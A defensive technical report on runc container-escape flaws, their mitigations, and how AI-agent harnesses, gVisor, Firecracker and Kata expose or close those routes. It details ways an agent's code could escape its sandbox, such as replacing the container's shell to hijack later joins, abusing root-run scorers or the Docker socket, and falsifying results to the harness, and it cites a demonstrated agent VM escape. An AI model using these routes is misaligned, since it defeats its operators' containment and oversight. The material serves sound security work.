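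User namespaces block the 2019 attack, according to Sarai, if the host's root user is not mapped into the container. */proc/self/exe overwrite from within a user namespace* (2026) describes Jan Wrobel's test of whether user namespaces alone are enough, using Drop, a sandboxing tool Wrobel develops. Drop's design hindered the attack at first, partly because its executable loads no shared libraries that an attacker could replace. Wrobel modified Drop to remove these obstacles and then overwrote its executable from inside the sandbox. The user who ran Drop owned both the executable and the sandboxed process. Wrobel concluded that rootless containers need a further defence unless root owns the runtime binary and nobody else can write to it.

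A runtime installed in a developer's home directory fails this condition. runc's sealed copy protects its binary even there, but other runtimes may not have an equivalent. Leaked directories have the same ownership problem. Root in a rootless container is usually the host user who started it, so an escape could expose that user's source code and login keys. Mapping the container's users to otherwise unused host IDs, as in Kubernetes, avoids this.

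For years, few operators used user namespaces. Kubernetes originally had to change the owner of every file in a volume before a pod could use it, which made pods with large volumes very slow to start. Newer kernels can instead translate the owner IDs when they mount the volume. User namespaces became generally available in Kubernetes in April 2026, ten years after the first proposal (Kubernetes, 2026), but each pod still has to request them with `hostUsers: false`.

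The remaining requirements, which Kubernetes (2025) sets out, are mostly about the age of the system:

- The kernel should be Linux 6.3 or later. Older ones can work, but not with the in-memory volume that holds the access token every pod gets by default.
- The container manager must be CRI-O or containerd 2.0 or later.
- Every volume needs a file system that supports the translation. In 2025 the network file system NFS did not.
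- The application must not need power over the host itself, for example to load a kernel module.

Before version 1.30, Kubernetes could create a pod without the requested user namespace if the runtime didn't support one. It now reports an error.

User namespaces also let a container reach more of the kernel. Edera, which sells a competing form of isolation and so has an interest in the result, tested 40 kernel operations from an unprivileged container on Linux 6.18. It could reach 8 without user namespaces and 27 with them. (Edera calls this a 262% increase, but its figures give 238%.) It also counted 40 kernel vulnerabilities over five years that an attacker can reach only with user namespaces. User namespaces do expose more kernel code, because root in a user namespace can hold capabilities over the container's own network and mounts, and the code behind them runs in the shared kernel.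 Operators should therefore keep the seccomp filter and the reduced capabilities when they turn user namespaces on. The protection against leaked descriptors is worth the added exposure, though this is less clear on a host that gets kernel updates late.

### SELinux

SELinux gives every process and file a label, and its policy determines which processes may use which files. These rules don't depend on user IDs, so they restrict root too.

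Daniel Walsh of Red Hat explained how SELinux stopped the 2019 attack. Container processes normally have the type container_t, which can write to ordinary files only if they have the type container_file_t. The runc binary has a different type, so the kernel refused the write and logged the attempt.

Unlike user namespaces, SELinux also controls access through descriptors that are already open, as Red Hat's 2017 experiment showed. Red Hat concludes that SELinux protects host content even when an attacker has obtained the descriptor.

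Project Atomic (2017), a project for container hosts, explained that the policy still let containers read some host files, such as the list of users in /etc/passwd. It blocked them from reading the password hashes in /etc/shadow, users' home directories and databases under /var. The policy dated from an earlier tool whose containers shared the host's /usr and perhaps /etc, and Docker users had come to rely on mounting files from there. The policy's author planned to remove access to default files in /etc, first in Fedora and later in Red Hat Enterprise Linux.

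Red Hat's *RHSB-2024-001 Leaky Vessels* says SELinux "prevents the container processes from accessing host content". Red Hat's *CVE-2024-21626* therefore lowers the 2024 flaw's impact on OpenShift, its version of Kubernetes, to Moderate. Sarai, a runc maintainer, wrote that such modules reduce the impact of an escape but don't stop it entirely. Both statements can be true. runc init changes its working directory before the container's label takes effect at execve, so the new program can still start in a host directory, but SELinux then limits what it can do there. Neither source describes a test with this flaw, so Sarai's more cautious wording is the better basis for planning.

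SELinux can also be active on a machine without confining its containers. In the 2019 announcement, Sarai warned that Fedora's default policy didn't block the attack, because container processes seemed to run under the runtime's own label. According to a footnote, this applied only to the moby-engine package, a build of Docker. Fedora's docker package and Podman were protected. Walsh explained that the tested moby-engine ran without the `--selinux-enabled` option, so it didn't give containers their restricted label. Docker's own package, docker-ce, was also vulnerable because it left the option off by default.

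Docker notes in its 2026 advice on the Copy Fail kernel flaw that SELinux enforcement still requires the daemon to run with `--selinux-enabled`, so checking that the host is in enforcing mode is not enough. The operator should also list the labels of running processes, for example with `ps -eZ`, and confirm that those in containers have `container_t` or another restricted type.

The main everyday difficulty is sharing files. A host directory needs a suitable label before a container can write to it. Docker can relabel the directory automatically, but relabeling a shared file such as /etc/passwd may break other confined programs on the host.

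### The other settings

AppArmor is the usual alternative to SELinux on Ubuntu and Debian. According to Sarai, its default profile did not block the 2019 attack. For the 2016 flaw, Jay recommended SELinux but was "not sure" about AppArmor. The default AppArmor profile may therefore not give the same protection as SELinux.

Seccomp and dropped capabilities made the 2016 attack harder by restricting ptrace, although the attack didn't strictly need ptrace. They did little against the later flaws. Dragon Sector's attack worked with Docker's default settings, and Brockmeier reports that the 2024 attack worked with an ordinary `docker run`. Both attacks mainly open files, change directory and start programs, which a seccomp filter can't block without breaking normal software. Dropping every remaining capability wouldn't help much either, because the container's root would still share a user ID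 with the owner of the host's most important files.

Running the container's programs as a non-root user is more effective. The 2016 and 2019 attacks require root in the container, and Walsh notes that OpenShift runs containers as non-root by default. The protection disappears if an administrator uses docker exec to start a root process in a container whose files the attacker controls. For the 2024 flaw, a non-root user would presumably reach fewer host files. But without a user namespace, user 1000 in the container is also user 1000 on the host, which often belongs to the first person given an account there. Many images need changes before they can run without root.

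Keeping the host's programs on a read-only file system blocks the 2019 attack, as long as the attacker can't make the file system writable. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-14298* treats the 2019 flaw as not exploitable on Atomic Host, a version of Red Hat's system built this way. Red Hat does not make the same claim for the 2016 flaw, which doesn't depend on overwriting a program. A read-only system directory would have protected the programs in it from the 2024 flaw, but not the host's writable files.

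Restricting containers to trusted images stops only the 2024 variants that need a malicious image, according to OSV's *GHSA-xr7r-f8xq-vfvv* (2024). Walsh describes the same limit for the 2019 flaw.

### Finding the runc that actually runs

These settings offer temporary protection, but only a fixed runtime removes the flaw. A machine can also have several copies of runc. Red Hat's *After updating docker to 1.12, starting existing containers will fail* shows a Docker installation whose configured runtime was called docker-runc. A 2017 Red Hat bug report places the program at /usr/libexec/docker/docker-runc-current. An administrator who typed `runc --version` on such a machine could have checked a different program from the one Docker used.

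Starting from the container manager is safer. Its configuration or the host's process list shows which runtime it calls. The operator can then follow any symbolic links to the actual file and use the package manager to find which package installed it. Docker, Podman and containerd may each use a different copy of the runtime, so every manager on the machine needs this check. If no package owns the file, somebody has to update it separately.

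Other products contain runc's code without using it to start containers. Red Hat found vulnerable code in oc, OpenShift's command-line tool, but saw little risk to the product that included it. Even so, the security lead for an IBM product reported in April 2024 that a finding about a bundled copy was blocking a monthly release (Hanwate, 2024, *CVE-2024-21626 runc*). Red Hat's first fix in that record is dated 2 February 2024, two days after disclosure. Notices for OpenShift versions continued until March 2025, and the later ones presumably concern bundled copies.

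The version number can also cause mistakes, because distributions often backport a fix, applying it to the old version they already ship instead of moving to a new one. Ubuntu's *runC / docker.io privileged container escape (CVE-2019-5736)* lists a repaired package for Ubuntu 16.04 whose version begins with 1.0.0~rc2. The original 1.0.0-rc2 is vulnerable, and only the rest of Ubuntu's version string shows that the package includes the fix. The operator therefore has to compare the full package version with the distributor's notice.

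Scanners usually compare versions too. According to its text, as reproduced by Vulners, a Nessus check for the 2024 flaw relied only on the version number that the software reported and did not test for the flaw itself. Some flaws have no CVE number to search for. Ubuntu notes that the LXC project did not assign one to its version of the 2019 flaw because it considers containers whose root user is also root on the host unsafe anyway.

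### Azurescape

In 2021 Unit 42 found that Microsoft's Azure Container Instances, which runs containers for customers who don't want to manage servers, was using a version of runc almost five years old. Unit 42's *Finding Azurescape* describes how the researchers deployed an image that reads the runtime executing it. They found version 1.0.0-rc2, released on 1 October 2016. They confirmed that it was vulnerable by running their own exploit for the 2019 flaw, which gave them root on the host.

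This alone did not expose other customers. Microsoft expected some container escapes, so it gave each customer a separate virtual machine and used a firewall to block traffic between the machines. But the machines belonged to shared Kubernetes clusters. The cluster that Unit 42 examined had about 120 machines and 100 customer pods.

The researchers first tried to exploit a known Kubernetes flaw, but Microsoft had already fixed it in its own components. While investigating why the attempt failed, they noticed that a Microsoft service called the bridge sent an access token with each request to run a command in a container. The request went to the customer's machine, which the researchers now controlled, so they could read the token. The token allowed commands in any pod in the cluster, including the pod that administers the cluster, so they could take over every customer's containers there.

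Microsoft stopped sending the token to customers' machines. Unit 42 then found a second way to take over the cluster, by altering an address that the bridge trusted, and Microsoft fixed that too.

Some of the old runtimes remained. In November 2021, two months after Unit 42's publication, a team called GRoomPang examined the same service. *Azure Container Instances Escape (EN)* (GRoomPang, 2022) reports that the team first found a newer version of runc, 1.0.0-rc10. But when the team put more than five containers in a group, or used an old type of volume, Microsoft's system placed the containers on machines that still had rc2, and the 2019 exploit worked again. GRoomPang could list other pods in the cluster but couldn't access other customers' resources. Microsoft fixed the remaining machines on 18 January 2022, almost three years after runc's maintainers released the patch.

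An operator who checked only a standard container would have missed these machines. An inventory has to cover every group of hosts, including those kept only to support an old feature.

### The update that removed two fixes

On 8 January 2020, Red Hat released an update of Docker for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 that dropped the fixes for both the 2016 and the 2019 runc flaws. According to Red Hat's bulletin, the update included a runc built from the master branch instead of the branch with Red Hat's own patches. Red Hat later gave the lost fixes their own numbers, CVE-2020-14300 and CVE-2020-14298, and scored each at 8.8 out of 10.

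The update also introduced a third flaw, CVE-2016-8867, which let a non-root process become root inside its container. This made the other two worse, because running as a non-root user was one of the best protections against them.

Red Hat released a correct build on 4 February but labelled the update a bug fix, and did not publish a security notice until 23 June. An operator who installed only security updates could have missed the February fix, although another security update released before June also contained it.

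Only build 1.13.1-108 was affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2020-14300* (2020) lists both earlier and later versions as safe. Build 108 came after the packages that had fixed both flaws, so the usual rule that any version after the fix is safe does not hold here. Red Hat issued the June notice so that customers and their scanners would recognise the bad build, and it contained no new fix for the flaws. Fowler (2020) opened one of the records, *CVE-2020-14298 docker*, on 18 June. Four days later Red Hat corrected its old claim that the 2016 attack needed CAP_SYS_PTRACE, presumably because the lost fix had prompted it to re-examine the flaw.

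SELinux, which was on by default in most of the affected products, limited the damage from losing the two fixes. It didn't prevent the third flaw, but that flaw's effects stayed within the container. OpenShift 3.11, Ceph Storage and several other products could have received the bad build because they installed Docker from the same source.

Patching was still the right policy. But a distributor's package can lose a fix it once had, so operators with many hosts should test for old flaws on a disposable machine after each runtime update. They also need to plan for interruptions. Installing Red Hat's repaired package restarted Docker and stopped all running containers.

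### Evidence of real attacks

There is little public evidence that criminals have exploited container flaws. In February 2024 Brockmeier had seen no reports of widespread exploitation, and couldn't tell whether the reason was quick patching, trusted images, security modules such as SELinux or the difficulty of the attacks. CIRCL's copy of the CVE record for the 2024 flaw lists the exploitation status as "poc", or proof of concept. Unit 42 knew of no attackers who had used Azurescape.

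Estimates of exposure are also uncertain. PT Security's *Runc · Runc · CVE-2024-21626* puts exposure at 80% or more of cloud environments but gives no source or method. An environment can also have a vulnerable copy of runc installed but never use it to start a container.

The two Azure cases are the best evidence that these attacks work outside a laboratory, since both teams escaped on a live commercial service. The lack of reported crimes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because after an escape through a leaked directory, the attacker reads and writes files with ordinary system calls, which many hosts don't log. SELinux does log the attempts it blocks.

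## Running an agent's commands in a container

An AI agent writes its commands as text, and a harness, the program outside the sandbox, passes each one into the container and returns the result. Many harnesses do this with docker exec, which gave attackers a way to exploit all three runc flaws. A harness may run docker exec hundreds of times in one task, always in a container whose files the agent can change.

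### How harnesses pass commands in

Inspect is an open-source framework for testing AI models, made by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In the examples in UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the container's main program only keeps the container running. When a tool runs a command, Inspect has Docker start a new process that joins the container. The tool can specify a user and a working directory. If it doesn't specify a user, the command runs as the sandbox's default user, which in Docker is root unless the image or the configuration sets another.

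UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes two shell tools in Inspect. The bash tool runs each command in a fresh session, while bash_session keeps one shell open and preserves its working directory. Reading a file from the sandbox requires a shell and the tar program in the container, so it presumably involves joining the container as well.

mini-SWE-agent, a small coding agent from a team at Princeton and Stanford, also treats each command separately. On an ordinary machine it starts a new process for every command, and mini-SWE-agent's *The minimal AI software engineering agent* explains that sandboxing it only means replacing that call with docker exec. A change of directory doesn't carry over to the next command, so the agent has to put `cd` in front of each one.

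The same team's earlier program, SWE-agent, instead starts a container together with one shell that stays open for the whole task, as its *Architecture* describes. The developers now recommend mini-SWE-agent as the default. Its *FAQ* gives three reasons for not keeping a shell open: it is hard to tell when a command has finished, a bad command can kill the shell, and interrupting a command can corrupt the output of later ones. These are good reasons, but the change also means that each command has to join the container separately.

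OpenHands, another coding agent, avoids joins. In its older design, it starts a server and a shell inside the container, and the program outside sends the server commands over a web interface. OpenHands' *Overview* describes a newer version that also runs its agent server inside the container.

Variant 2 of the 2024 flaw fails if the command starts in "/". runc exec starts commands there by default, but a harness that uses docker exec may start them elsewhere. In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, commands start in the container's configured working directory unless the developer sets another. Many images configure a project directory such as /app, so leaving the option out doesn't guarantee that commands start in "/".

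### When the caller is a program

When the maintainers rated variants 2 and 3b of the 2024 flaw, they counted an administrator's routine runc exec as "user interaction". A harness runs such commands automatically, so these attacks don't need a person to act.

If user interaction is no longer required, variant 3b rises from 8.2 to 8.8, above variant 3a, the malicious-image attack that the maintainers scored highest. Variant 2 rises from 7.2 to 7.5. Variant 2 was also originally scored as a complex attack, partly because the attacker has to work out which directory the next command will start in. An agent knows this because its own commands start there. If the attack is also rated as simple, variant 2 reaches 8.4.

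A harness often meets the other conditions too:

- **Root in the container.** The 2016 and 2019 attacks need it, and many images run as root by default.
- **A program the attacker can replace.** The harness usually starts the same shell every time, and root in the container can overwrite that shell.
- **A process that waits.** UK AISI notes that a detached process keeps running between calls to Inspect's bash tool, although each call gets a fresh shell. This is useful for long jobs, but it also lets hostile code wait for the next join.

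Running the agent as a non-root user removes some of these opportunities. The user can't overwrite the system's shell, and it can't replace its top-level working directory unless it can write to the parent directory. It can still replace any subdirectory it owns. UK AISI warns operators not to rely on a non-root user to contain an adversarial model, because a capable one may become root in its container.

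An agent can run hostile code even if its model isn't hostile. It may read a web page or source file containing an attacker's instructions and follow them. It may also install a software package that runs the attacker's code during installation. In that case the model makes no visible mistake, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't help. The runtime can't tell these cases apart because each appears only as a process in the container.

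Cutting off the network makes it harder for injected instructions and malicious packages to get in. Inspect's generated Docker configuration does this, but a developer who supplies their own configuration replaces all of it, including the network setting. Code already in the container can exploit the runc flaws without a network.

### The arithmetic of repeated joins

The 2016 attack could depend on winning a race during a join. If the attacker wins with probability p each time and the joins are independent, the chance of at least one success in n joins is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table applies this to three assumed values of p:

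| Chance per join | After 23 joins | After 100 joins | After 500 joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 50% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 21% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

An agent can easily run this many commands. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study*, which describes how to train models on software tasks, allows up to 100 commands in each training attempt and up to 500 in a benchmark run. NVIDIA uses Apptainer, a different container system, so these figures show how many commands an agent may run but don't measure the risk from runc.

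There can be more joins than commands because Inspect may retry a command up to twice if Docker doesn't respond in time, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*. The original command may still be running when Inspect retries it.

Harnesses also run many containers at once. By default, Inspect allows twice as many Docker sandboxes as the machine has processors. A machine with 64 processors could therefore run 128 containers, and if each agent ran 100 commands, that would make 12,800 joins. If all the containers came from an image with a malicious package, an attack that worked once in 10,000 joins would have a 72% chance of reaching the host.

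The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. Suppose the race succeeds 6% of the time on half of all hosts and never on the rest. The average is still 3%, but after 100 joins on a randomly chosen host, the chance of an escape is about 50% instead of 95%. The formula overstates the risk for a single host whenever hosts differ like this, and it understates the risk if the attacker learns from failed attempts.

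runc's maintainers patched the 2016 flaw long ago, so these figures don't describe a current runtime. They would apply to a new race of the same kind. The later flaws were worse in this respect because they didn't depend on a rare success. Once an attacker had replaced the shell in the container, the next join was usually enough, and an occasional docker exec was almost as dangerous as a constant stream of them.

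### Four ways to run commands

A harness's design determines how often it joins the container and what it trusts there. The table compares four designs on an unpatched runtime:

| Design | What it would have avoided | Main cost | New risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| docker exec for every command | None of the three flaws | Starting runc each time | Every command is a join |
| A command server that starts with the container, and no later joins | The 2016 flaw, the docker exec route of the 2019 flaw, and variants 2 and 3b of the 2024 flaw | Adding the server to every image | Hostile code can attack the server |
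| A fresh container for each task, with docker exec inside it | None of the three, but hostile code has less time to wait | Setting up each container again | Files copied between containers can carry hostile code |
| docker exec in "/", with the shell then changing directory | Variant 2 of the 2024 flaw | Almost none | Mistakes in building the shell command |

#### A command server

The command server would have prevented the most attacks. With a trusted image and no process joining the container after it started, code inside could not have used any of the three flaws. A malicious image could still have exploited the 2019 flaw and variants 1 and 3a of the 2024 flaw when the container started.

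This design is harder to keep to than it looks, because other things can cause a join. Docker's health checks run commands in the container, and so does a developer who opens a shell there to see what the agent is doing. Even a persistent shell doesn't reduce joins if the harness uses docker exec to start a small helper program each time it sends the shell a command.

Restarting a stopped container is a less obvious problem, because Docker keeps the files that the agent changed and has runc start the main program again. If the agent has tampered with those files, the restart is as dangerous as running a malicious image. A harness that needs to recover from a crash should create a new container from the original image.

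The server also adds risks, because it shares the container with hostile code that may be able to stop it, change it or send false results to the harness. An agent with root can also falsify results without the server, by replacing the programs that docker exec starts. But a server that runs as root gives a non-root agent a root process to attack. Inspect's own tool server has to run as root to run commands as different users. If the server also runs the agent, the code the agent runs may be able to reach the model's credentials.

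#### A fresh container

Using a fresh container for each task removes waiting processes and altered programs before the next task begins, but it doesn't prevent any of the attacks during the task. Inspect works this way, giving each sample (its term for a single test case) a separate sandbox. The benefit depends on how likely an attack is to succeed. In the calculation above, a limit of 100 joins keeps the chance of an escape to 10% if each join has a 0.1% risk, but at 3% per join the attacker will probably succeed before the task ends.

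A harness could avoid joining a running container by creating a new one for every command, but the agent's work has to survive between commands. If the harness carries over only a project directory, each command starts with clean copies of the system's programs. If it saves the whole file system as a new image, the next container starts from an image that the agent could have modified.

#### Starting in "/"

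The easiest change is to start each command in "/" and have the shell change to the project directory. The shell does this after execve, when the leaked descriptor is gone, so the agent can't reach it by replacing the project directory with a link. Agents that use mini-SWE-agent already change directory in the shell, but the harness still has to tell Docker to start in "/". It should also pass the directory name to the shell as a separate value, because a name pasted into the command could itself contain a command.

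This design does nothing against variant 3b, since the attacker can still replace the shell.

#### Choosing between them

An operator who runs short tasks from a trusted image gets the best protection by combining a command server with a fresh container for each task. Three patched flaws are a weak reason to rewrite an existing harness built around docker exec. It is easier to set the working directory to "/", run as a non-root user and replace the container after each task, and each of these changes removes something that a past attack needed.

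None of this replaces updating runc, and a harness may not detect an old version. Inspect requires Docker 24.0.6 or later, but 24.0.6 came out in September 2023, before the 2024 flaw was fixed. UK AISI says the check covers only the features Inspect needs, and that operators are responsible for security updates, including those for runc.

### Images and the container daemon

The advice to run only trusted images is hard to follow with agents. By default, Inspect builds the Dockerfile it finds in an evaluation task's directory, so anyone who runs a downloaded evaluation also runs its author's image. OpenHands' older design builds a new image on top of one the user supplies. On an unpatched runtime, a malicious base image could exploit variant 1 of the 2024 flaw during such a build.

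The contents behind a trusted image name can change. For example, Inspect's default image is python:3.12-bookworm, and its publisher can put a new image under that name. An operator can specify an exact version by its digest, a value calculated from the image's contents, but UK AISI points out that the operator then has to update the digest to get newer versions.

Software projects often use containers, so a coding agent may need to write a Dockerfile, build it and run the resulting image. If the harness does this on the host, it runs whatever image the agent chooses. Variants 1 and 3a, which normally rely on tricking a user into running a malicious image, then no longer require that deception.

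Giving the agent direct access to Docker is worse. Docker's daemon, the background program that manages containers, normally runs as root and accepts commands through a socket. A process that can use this socket can have the daemon start a container with the host's whole file system mounted inside, so it can reach the host without a flaw in runc. Docker's *Advanced configurations* lists an option to mount the socket in its agent sandboxes, while the guidance for OpenClaw, an agent program, is not to mount it in OpenClaw's sandboxes. According to UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, developer tools and hastily built harnesses can easily expose the socket.

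A safer arrangement is to run a separate daemon inside the sandbox. OpenHands offers this in its enterprise product, where agents can build and run images without touching the host's daemon. Code that escapes an inner container reaches the sandbox, not the host. However, a daemon inside an ordinary container usually needs extra privileges that weaken the outer container, so the operator has to check how the sandbox supports the daemon. The inner daemon also has its own copy of runc, which needs updates.

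An agent can also gain access to the host through the harness's configuration. UK AISI describes an agent that can write to the host directory holding its container configuration file. The agent could edit that file to give the next container more privileges, or plant a symbolic link so that a later mount exposes a different part of the host. Inspect therefore blocks writable host mounts unless the developer explicitly allows them. The suggested alternatives are copying files in or using a Docker-managed volume.

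### Several agents in one container

When agents share a container, one agent can attack the runtime as it joins the container to run another agent's command. Suppose a research agent reads untrusted web pages and a coding agent works in the same container with access to a private code repository. If a web page takes over the research agent, hostile code can wait in the container for the coding agent's next command. If the runtime is unpatched, that code could reach the host when the runtime joins the container.

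Harnesses often pass access tokens to a command as environment variables. On Linux, a process can read another process's environment under /proc if it passes the kernel's ptrace access check. If a research agent and a coding agent run as the same user with the same capabilities, the research agent can read the coding agent's token. Running them as separate users prevents this, as long as neither can become root.

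The danger is greater when the process joining the container has more privileges than the agent's own processes. According to Docker's manual, a process started with `docker exec` has the container's capabilities unless the caller adds the `--privileged` option. An agent that has replaced the container's shell can wait for somebody to use that option, perhaps to fix a problem in the container. The replacement then runs with the extra capabilities, which may be enough to reach the host even if runc works correctly.

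The more privileged process in a sandbox is often the one that grades the agent's work. In Inspect, the code that decides whether the agent succeeded, called a scorer, can run commands in the same sandbox as the agent. If a scorer runs the project's tests as root and the agent could edit those tests, the agent's code runs as root. This gives a non-root agent the root access it lacked for the 2019 attack.

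A scorer that only reads files can have a similar problem. If it reads an agent's output file as root, the agent can replace the file with a link to something only root may read. Inspect lets the scorer specify a user for each read or write and applies that user's permissions even when following links. It doesn't choose the right user automatically, so the developer has to pass the same one that the agent's tools use.

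PSRL's *SWE Agentic RL*, a recipe for training models on software tasks with mini-SWE-agent, grades the work in a fresh container. Processes the agent left running can't interfere with grading, and any replacement programs it installed are absent unless the harness copies them. The agent's code still has to run during grading, so the grader's container needs the same restrictions as the agent's and should hold only credentials the agent was allowed to have.

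## Choosing between a container, gVisor and a virtual machine for an agent

In all three runc flaws, code in the container could use a host process's references because both ran on the same kernel. An operator can remove this route by giving the agent its own kernel.

Two common ways to do this are gVisor and virtual machines. gVisor, from Google, is a kernel written as an ordinary program that answers the container's system calls in place of the host's kernel. A virtual machine boots a full operating system kernel on virtual hardware. The system inside is called the guest, and a host program called the virtual machine monitor (VMM) runs it and provides its virtual devices. Firecracker, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a VMM for small virtual machines that start quickly. Kata Containers puts containers inside small virtual machines and can replace runc under Kubernetes.

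### Where the host's descriptors are

Every design has host descriptors open somewhere:

| Design | Who holds host descriptors | Can code inside refer to them? | What it can ask of the host |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| runc | runc init, and the container's program for anything it inherits | Yes, if one is within reach | Any system call the seccomp filter allows |
| gVisor, directfs off | Mainly the gofer, a helper process | No | File operations on the container's files, through gVisor's kernel and the gofer |
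| gVisor, directfs on | The gofer and gVisor's kernel | Only by taking over gVisor's kernel | The same operations, mostly without the gofer |
| Firecracker | The Firecracker process | Only by taking over Firecracker | Reading and writing a virtual disk, sending network packets |
| Kata with a shared directory | The VMM and a file server | Only by taking over one of them | The same, plus file operations in the shared directory |

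In a virtual machine, descriptor 7 is an entry in the guest kernel's own table, and /proc shows only the guest's processes. gVisor's kernel also keeps its own tables. When a harness runs another command, the new process starts under the guest or gVisor kernel, so there is no process entering from the host to inspect, as in 2016, and no host executable to reopen, as in 2019. If an operator also runs a container inside the virtual machine and its runtime leaks a descriptor, the descriptor leads to the guest's files.

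### gVisor's file helper

gVisor's kernel is called the Sentry. According to gVisor's introduction for security researchers, the Sentry never passes a sandboxed program's system call through to the host. It has its own implementation of each call it supports, and it makes a limited set of host calls when it needs something. To break out, an attacker would have to take over the Sentry and then also defeat the host kernel's restrictions on it.

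In gVisor's original design, the Sentry could not open files itself (gVisor, 2019). A separate process outside the sandbox, the gofer, opened them for it. Google had built the gofer for remote file systems, whose access keys had to be kept from a compromised sandbox. Files on the same machine had no such keys, but every request to the gofer still took time.

In 2023 gVisor's developers therefore made a faster mode, directfs, the default. It works as follows, according to gVisor (2023):

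1. The gofer enters a new mount namespace, assembles the container's file tree there and makes it the root.
2. The Sentry's process enters its own namespaces and makes an empty directory its root.
3. The gofer sends the Sentry a descriptor for each of the container's mount points.
4. The Sentry opens files relative to these descriptors.

gVisor deliberately lets a process close to hostile code hold directory descriptors that another process opened outside the sandbox, as runc did by accident. But gVisor's descriptors give access only to the container's own files, and the Sentry can't use ".." to climb above them. runc has no such barrier around its cgroup directory. The Sentry also has no access to the host's /proc, and its seccomp filter makes it refuse symbolic links when it opens files. gVisor's *Filesystem* mentions a safeguard against leaking host descriptors when the sandbox starts.

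The drawback of directfs is that it makes the Sentry more powerful, letting it open files itself and giving it capabilities that override ordinary file permissions. An attacker who took over the Sentry could use the container's files directly, though the container could already use most of them, and could try more host system calls. gVisor's developers acknowledge that they now rely less on the filter and more on Linux's isolation of file systems.

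In their tests, directfs made looking up a file's details more than twice as fast, but real workloads took only 12% less time. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would run only slightly slower without directfs, so an operator who wants the stricter design can turn it off.

An audit of gVisor should start with the gofer, since a leaked host descriptor would do the most damage there. The gofer opens /proc/self/fd so that it can reopen descriptors, according to gVisor's *package fsgofer*. An operator can also deliberately pass a host descriptor into the sandbox with gVisor's `--pass-fd` option, and gVisor's design can't protect against an unwise choice of descriptor.

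### Firecracker's jailer

A companion program called the jailer starts Firecracker and confines it. According to Firecracker's guide, the jailer checks its arguments, then closes every inherited descriptor except standard input, output and error. It then enters a new mount namespace, changes its root and working directories, drops root privileges and executes Firecracker. Closing the descriptors before these steps avoids the mistake behind runc's 2024 flaw.

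Firecracker's jailer also copies the Firecracker program into each jail so that the new process shares no memory with other Firecracker processes, according to a later version of Firecracker's guide. This resembles runc's sealed copy. The operator has to place any disk image the guest needs inside the jail, and Firecracker opens it from there.

If a harness leaves a descriptor open, the jailer closes it before Firecracker starts. Even if the jailer missed it, the guest would have to take over Firecracker to use the descriptor. The program boxlite, which is used to embed virtual machines in other software, also closes inherited descriptors, as does *landstrip*, a sandbox for coding agents (Sakkinen, 2026).

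AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a path flaw in the jailer itself. Under certain circumstances, a user could make the jailer overwrite files on the host through a symbolic link. AWS recommends that operators who can't update give only trusted users access to the jail's folder, which suggests that an attacker needs access to the host, not just the guest.

### Sharing a folder with a virtual machine

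A coding agent needs the project's files. The operator can copy them into a virtual machine or share a host directory with it. Sharing commonly uses virtio-fs, in which the guest's kernel sends file requests to a server on the host. On Linux this server is often virtiofsd, which, according to its manual, keeps references to every file the guest has opened or looked up.

On a Mac, Apple's virtualization software can run the virtual machine. A Docker engineer quoted in *File Handle Exhaustion Issue with com.apple.Virtualization.VirtualMachine in VZ Environment* explained that this software opens host descriptors on the virtual machine's behalf and doesn't reliably close them, so they accumulate until the host reaches its limit. This resource leak is a nuisance, but the guest can't refer to any of those descriptors.

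The guest can still send requests, and the host's safety depends on how the server handles them. By default, virtiofsd makes the shared directory its own root, so a bad path can't lead outside it. An early version had a weakness similar to runc's leaks. It kept a descriptor for /proc/self/fd open, and Hajnoczi warned in *Virtiofsd Security Guide* that attackers could use it to reach files outside the shared directory.

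In one of its modes, Kata Containers 3.30 turned this protection off and ran virtiofsd as root, without the restricted root directory or the seccomp filter. Bombo (2026), in *CVE-2026-47243*, explains that root in the guest could send requests directly to virtiofsd and have it create symbolic links in sensitive places on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) scores the flaw at 9.2 and describes it as a way to get from root in the guest to root on the host. Kata's developers fixed it in version 3.31.0. A second flaw, described in GCVE's *CVE-2026-44210* (2026), let an attacker escape by using pod settings that Kata accepted by default to insert arguments into the command that starts virtiofsd.

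virtiofsd's manual advises against running it without isolation. Bombo's advisory therefore describes a bad configuration of a sound design, but an operator who had chosen Kata for its stronger boundary would have had no reason to look for it.

### The reopened path in Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in small virtual machines. On macOS, its file server had a flaw, CVE-2026-77179, that Docker disclosed in September 2026. When the server reopened a deleted file that was still in use, it used a path it had stored earlier. A hostile guest could first replace a directory in that path with a symbolic link, causing the server to open something outside the shared folder.

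The guest could read or change any file that the VMM's user could, and might then be able to run code on the host. Intruder's *CVE-2026-77179* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 and lists versions from 0.28.0 up to the fix in 0.42.0 as affected. Docker's description there reports no attack on a user, and the severity record leaves the field for known exploits undefined, so these records show no sign that anyone used the flaw on a live system.

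This is the reverse of runc's 2024 flaw, because here the server relied on a path where a descriptor would have been safer.

Version 0.42.0 also fixed a flaw in the program that connects the guest to sockets on the host. According to stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes*, the program checked that a socket's path was inside the shared folder, then used the path again to connect. Between those two steps, the guest could swap a directory and reach any socket the program could, including one belonging to a privileged service.

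Two other flaws from August 2026 affected the usual precautions of attaching folders read-only and copying files instead of sharing them. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026) records that a folder the operator had attached read-only stayed writable from inside the sandbox. Imperva's *CopyEscape* describes how retrieving a file from a hostile sandbox could write to a different place on the host.

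Claude Cowork, an agent product from Anthropic, runs in a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac. In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI showed that the agent could escape it, according to SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability*. They had connected only one folder to a new session, but the agent read and wrote files across the Mac. *Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026) attributes this to a Linux kernel bug combined with four gaps in the design. The design gaps matter more here because a bug in the guest's Linux kernel can give the agent root in the guest, but the Mac doesn't run Linux, so something on the host must have given the agent access to the Mac's files. This was a demonstration on the real product by researchers who controlled the machine, not an attack on a customer.

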